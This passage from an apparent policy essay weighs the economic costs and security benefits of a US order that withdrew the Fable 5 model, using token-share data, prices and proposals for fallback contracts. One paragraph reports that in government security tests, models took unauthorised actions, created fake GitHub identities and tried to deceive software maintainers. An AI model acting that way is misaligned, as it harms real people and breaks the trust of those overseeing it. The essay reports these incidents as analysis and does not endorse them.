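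Customers are certainly using more Chinese models. The best figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter, which published an annual review, *State of AI 2026* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) tracks OpenRouter's weekly totals, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count for American companies. 凤凰网's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026) is based on a Wall Street Journal report on spending.

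| Measure on OpenRouter | Before the June order | Afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' share of all tokens | 31% in early December 2025 | 78% in late November | OpenRouter |
| Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens | Under 10% in mid-2025 | About 60% in July | eWeek |
| Share of coding spending going to Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek | About 4% in early December 2025 | 34% in mid-November | 凤凰网 |

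The shift began before the order. By mid-September, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly tokens for 20 weeks in a row, so their lead began around 27 April, more than six weeks before the shutdown. Open-weight models passed half of all tokens in February. The order could still have sped up the shift, but the weekly figures for the shutdown don't show whether it did. Use of OpenRouter rose by about 6% in the week to 15 June, and three of Anthropic's Claude models stayed in the top ten. Digital Today links the gap between Chinese and American models at that time to American companies' move away from flat-rate pricing.

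American businesses' purchases in July, when the shutdown was still recent, are a better test. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose, as described above. The share of AI-using businesses that paid for platforms offering open models rose by only 0.2 percentage points, to 6.1%, and Ramp found that first-time buyers were still choosing American developers. This is fairly strong evidence against a sudden flight from American models, at least among American companies. No comparable public figures exist for foreign customers, who have the most reason to worry about another order.

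Price explains much more of the change. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares it with an open model that cost 30% as much and scored two points lower on a general index of ability. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell 84% between January and late November. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and slightly more to the reuse of stored input. American developers have been cutting prices too. By late summer, the average price businesses paid had fallen 41% from its March peak, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

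Token counts also exaggerate how much business has moved. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Anthropic has about 12% of the tokens but roughly half the spending, according to an analysis quoted by Fortune (2026). These figures also exclude large companies that buy directly from a developer or through Bedrock. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tokens on a second marketplace, run by the web company Vercel, where open-weight models had a 56% share in August.

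Defenders of restrictions reply that the Chinese models are behind. Mozilla puts the gap between the best open and closed models at about four months, but the gap varies a lot by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of work in a computer terminal, but trailed Fable 5 by 92 points on a test of professional knowledge work that rates models by comparing their answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. Most of the results come from the developers themselves.

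A customer who lost Fable 5 in June could therefore do at least as well with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 as with most Chinese models. This argument holds for an 18-day restriction but weakens with time. After four months, an open-weight model may do what the restricted one did, and the American developer would then lose customers without the restriction keeping the ability from anyone. The gap in hacking ability may be longer than four months, which would give officials more time.

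The August framework could also help Chinese developers because it covers only closed models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that its treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). Delaying every American model by 30 days for a review would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, but nobody has shown that the reviews are causing delays close to that long.

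### What large companies gain

The three largest developers have already influenced the rules. In their comments on the draft framework, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's summary of a Politico report. These tests compare versions of a product by giving them to different users. Smaller developers weren't there to ask for the rules they wanted, though this one may well be sensible.

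Large developers can also spread the cost of a review over far more sales. Suppose secure facilities, cleared staff and lawyers cost $5 million for each model. That is less than 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $65 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. These figures are invented, and no small developer has published what a review cost it. A small developer with one product also has nothing else new to sell while it waits.

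The review may burden few small developers for now, because few of them train closed models that are good enough at hacking to count as covered. Developers that publish their weights do not face the review, and Nolan notes that this could help companies trying to catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more worried about a "closed AI oligopoly" than about Chinese competition. If so, leaving out open models was partly meant to help smaller companies.

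Security companies gain more from a head start than other customers do, because they can build a new model into products before their competitors have it. Two weeks' early access to a general model is probably worth little to an ordinary business. Most of Ramp's business customers didn't rush to buy Fable 5 when they could. Miles Clements of Accel, an investor in Anthropic, told Hammond that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier".

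Knowing the unpublished rules may help a company more than getting the model early, because the company can fix whatever would exclude it before it applies. Nobody has measured whether this knowledge has changed any company's market share. Anthropic was large and had seen more of the government's thinking than almost anyone, but it still lost its best model for 18 days.

### The harm that a restriction may prevent

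The restriction could be worth all of these costs. If sellers, customers and defenders together lost $1 billion, and the restriction lowered the chance of a $50 billion cyberattack by two percentage points, it would break even. But nobody can tell whether it lowered the chance by two percentage points or by 0.02.

The absence of an attack doesn't show whether the restriction prevented one. An attacker who can't use Fable 5 may turn to another model, so officials should count only the extra damage that Fable 5 would have made possible. Anthropic's evidence about the reported jailbreak suggests that this extra damage was close to zero, but officials also worried that the method might unlock other capabilities. If agencies used those 18 days to fix serious vulnerabilities in their own systems, as one official had hoped, the order had a benefit that the public can't see.

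Insurers normally put a price on the risk of rare disasters, but they may be unable to do so for a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. Most of the people harmed would be outsiders, such as a power company's customers, and a developer deciding when to release a model has little financial reason to count all of their losses.

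There is some direct evidence that the danger is real. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during security tests in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software. Nolan says the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary Fable 5 customers would not have had the same model. The tests were also run by a government institute, which would have had access under almost any restriction, so the incidents support safeguards and careful testing more than they support restricting who can be a customer.

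### Making restrictions cheaper

Restricting what a model does would be the cheapest change. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's classifiers flagged under 5% of sessions. If the model earned $10 billion a year and 5% of that came from cybersecurity requests, a government order to refuse all such requests for 18 days would have cost at most $25 million, compared with $320 million for a full withdrawal. Even if imprecise filters blocked twice as much, the cost would be under $50 million. These savings depend on the filters stopping the jailbreak.

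Short, fixed review periods limit the loss when nothing less than a full restriction is enough. In the example, each day of withdrawal costs the developer about $18 million, so ending it after a week would save nearly $200 million. Before release, the delay depends largely on whether officials test at the same time as the developer. If the developer needs three weeks for its own final checks and the government's 30-day review starts at the same time, the review delays the release by only nine days. The framework makes simultaneous testing harder by encouraging companies to submit models that are almost ready to launch. A deadline will also do little to reassure anyone unless the developer may release the model if officials haven't finished by then.

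Published criteria would help small developers and customers most, because they have the least access to officials. The senators wanted to know how officials decide that a model is a security risk, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. They would have accepted a classified annex for the sensitive parts. With published criteria, a developer could work out early whether its next model was likely to need a review, and raise enough money to get through one. Officials would lose some freedom to respond to dangers they hadn't foreseen, so the criteria would need an emergency exception, with a short time limit to keep it from becoming routine.

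Contracts can reduce customers' losses without any change in policy. A customer could ask its supplier to name a fallback model, reserve enough computing capacity for it, charge the lower of the two models' prices, and notify the customer whenever a request goes to the fallback. The capacity clause matters because every other customer will be switching in the same hour. Anthropic warns investors about customers who demand extra protections, and it probably means terms like these, which would move part of the cost from customers to the developer and the cloud distributor.

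A fallback from the same developer would have worked in June, when Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. It would fail if the government acted against the developer as a whole, as the Pentagon did. A hospital that can't tolerate an interruption needs a second developer's model or an open-weight one on its own servers, and somebody has to test it each time either model changes. For the company with 40 automated tasks, each round of testing costs another $24,000, which a business spending $6,000 a month on AI may reasonably decide not to pay.
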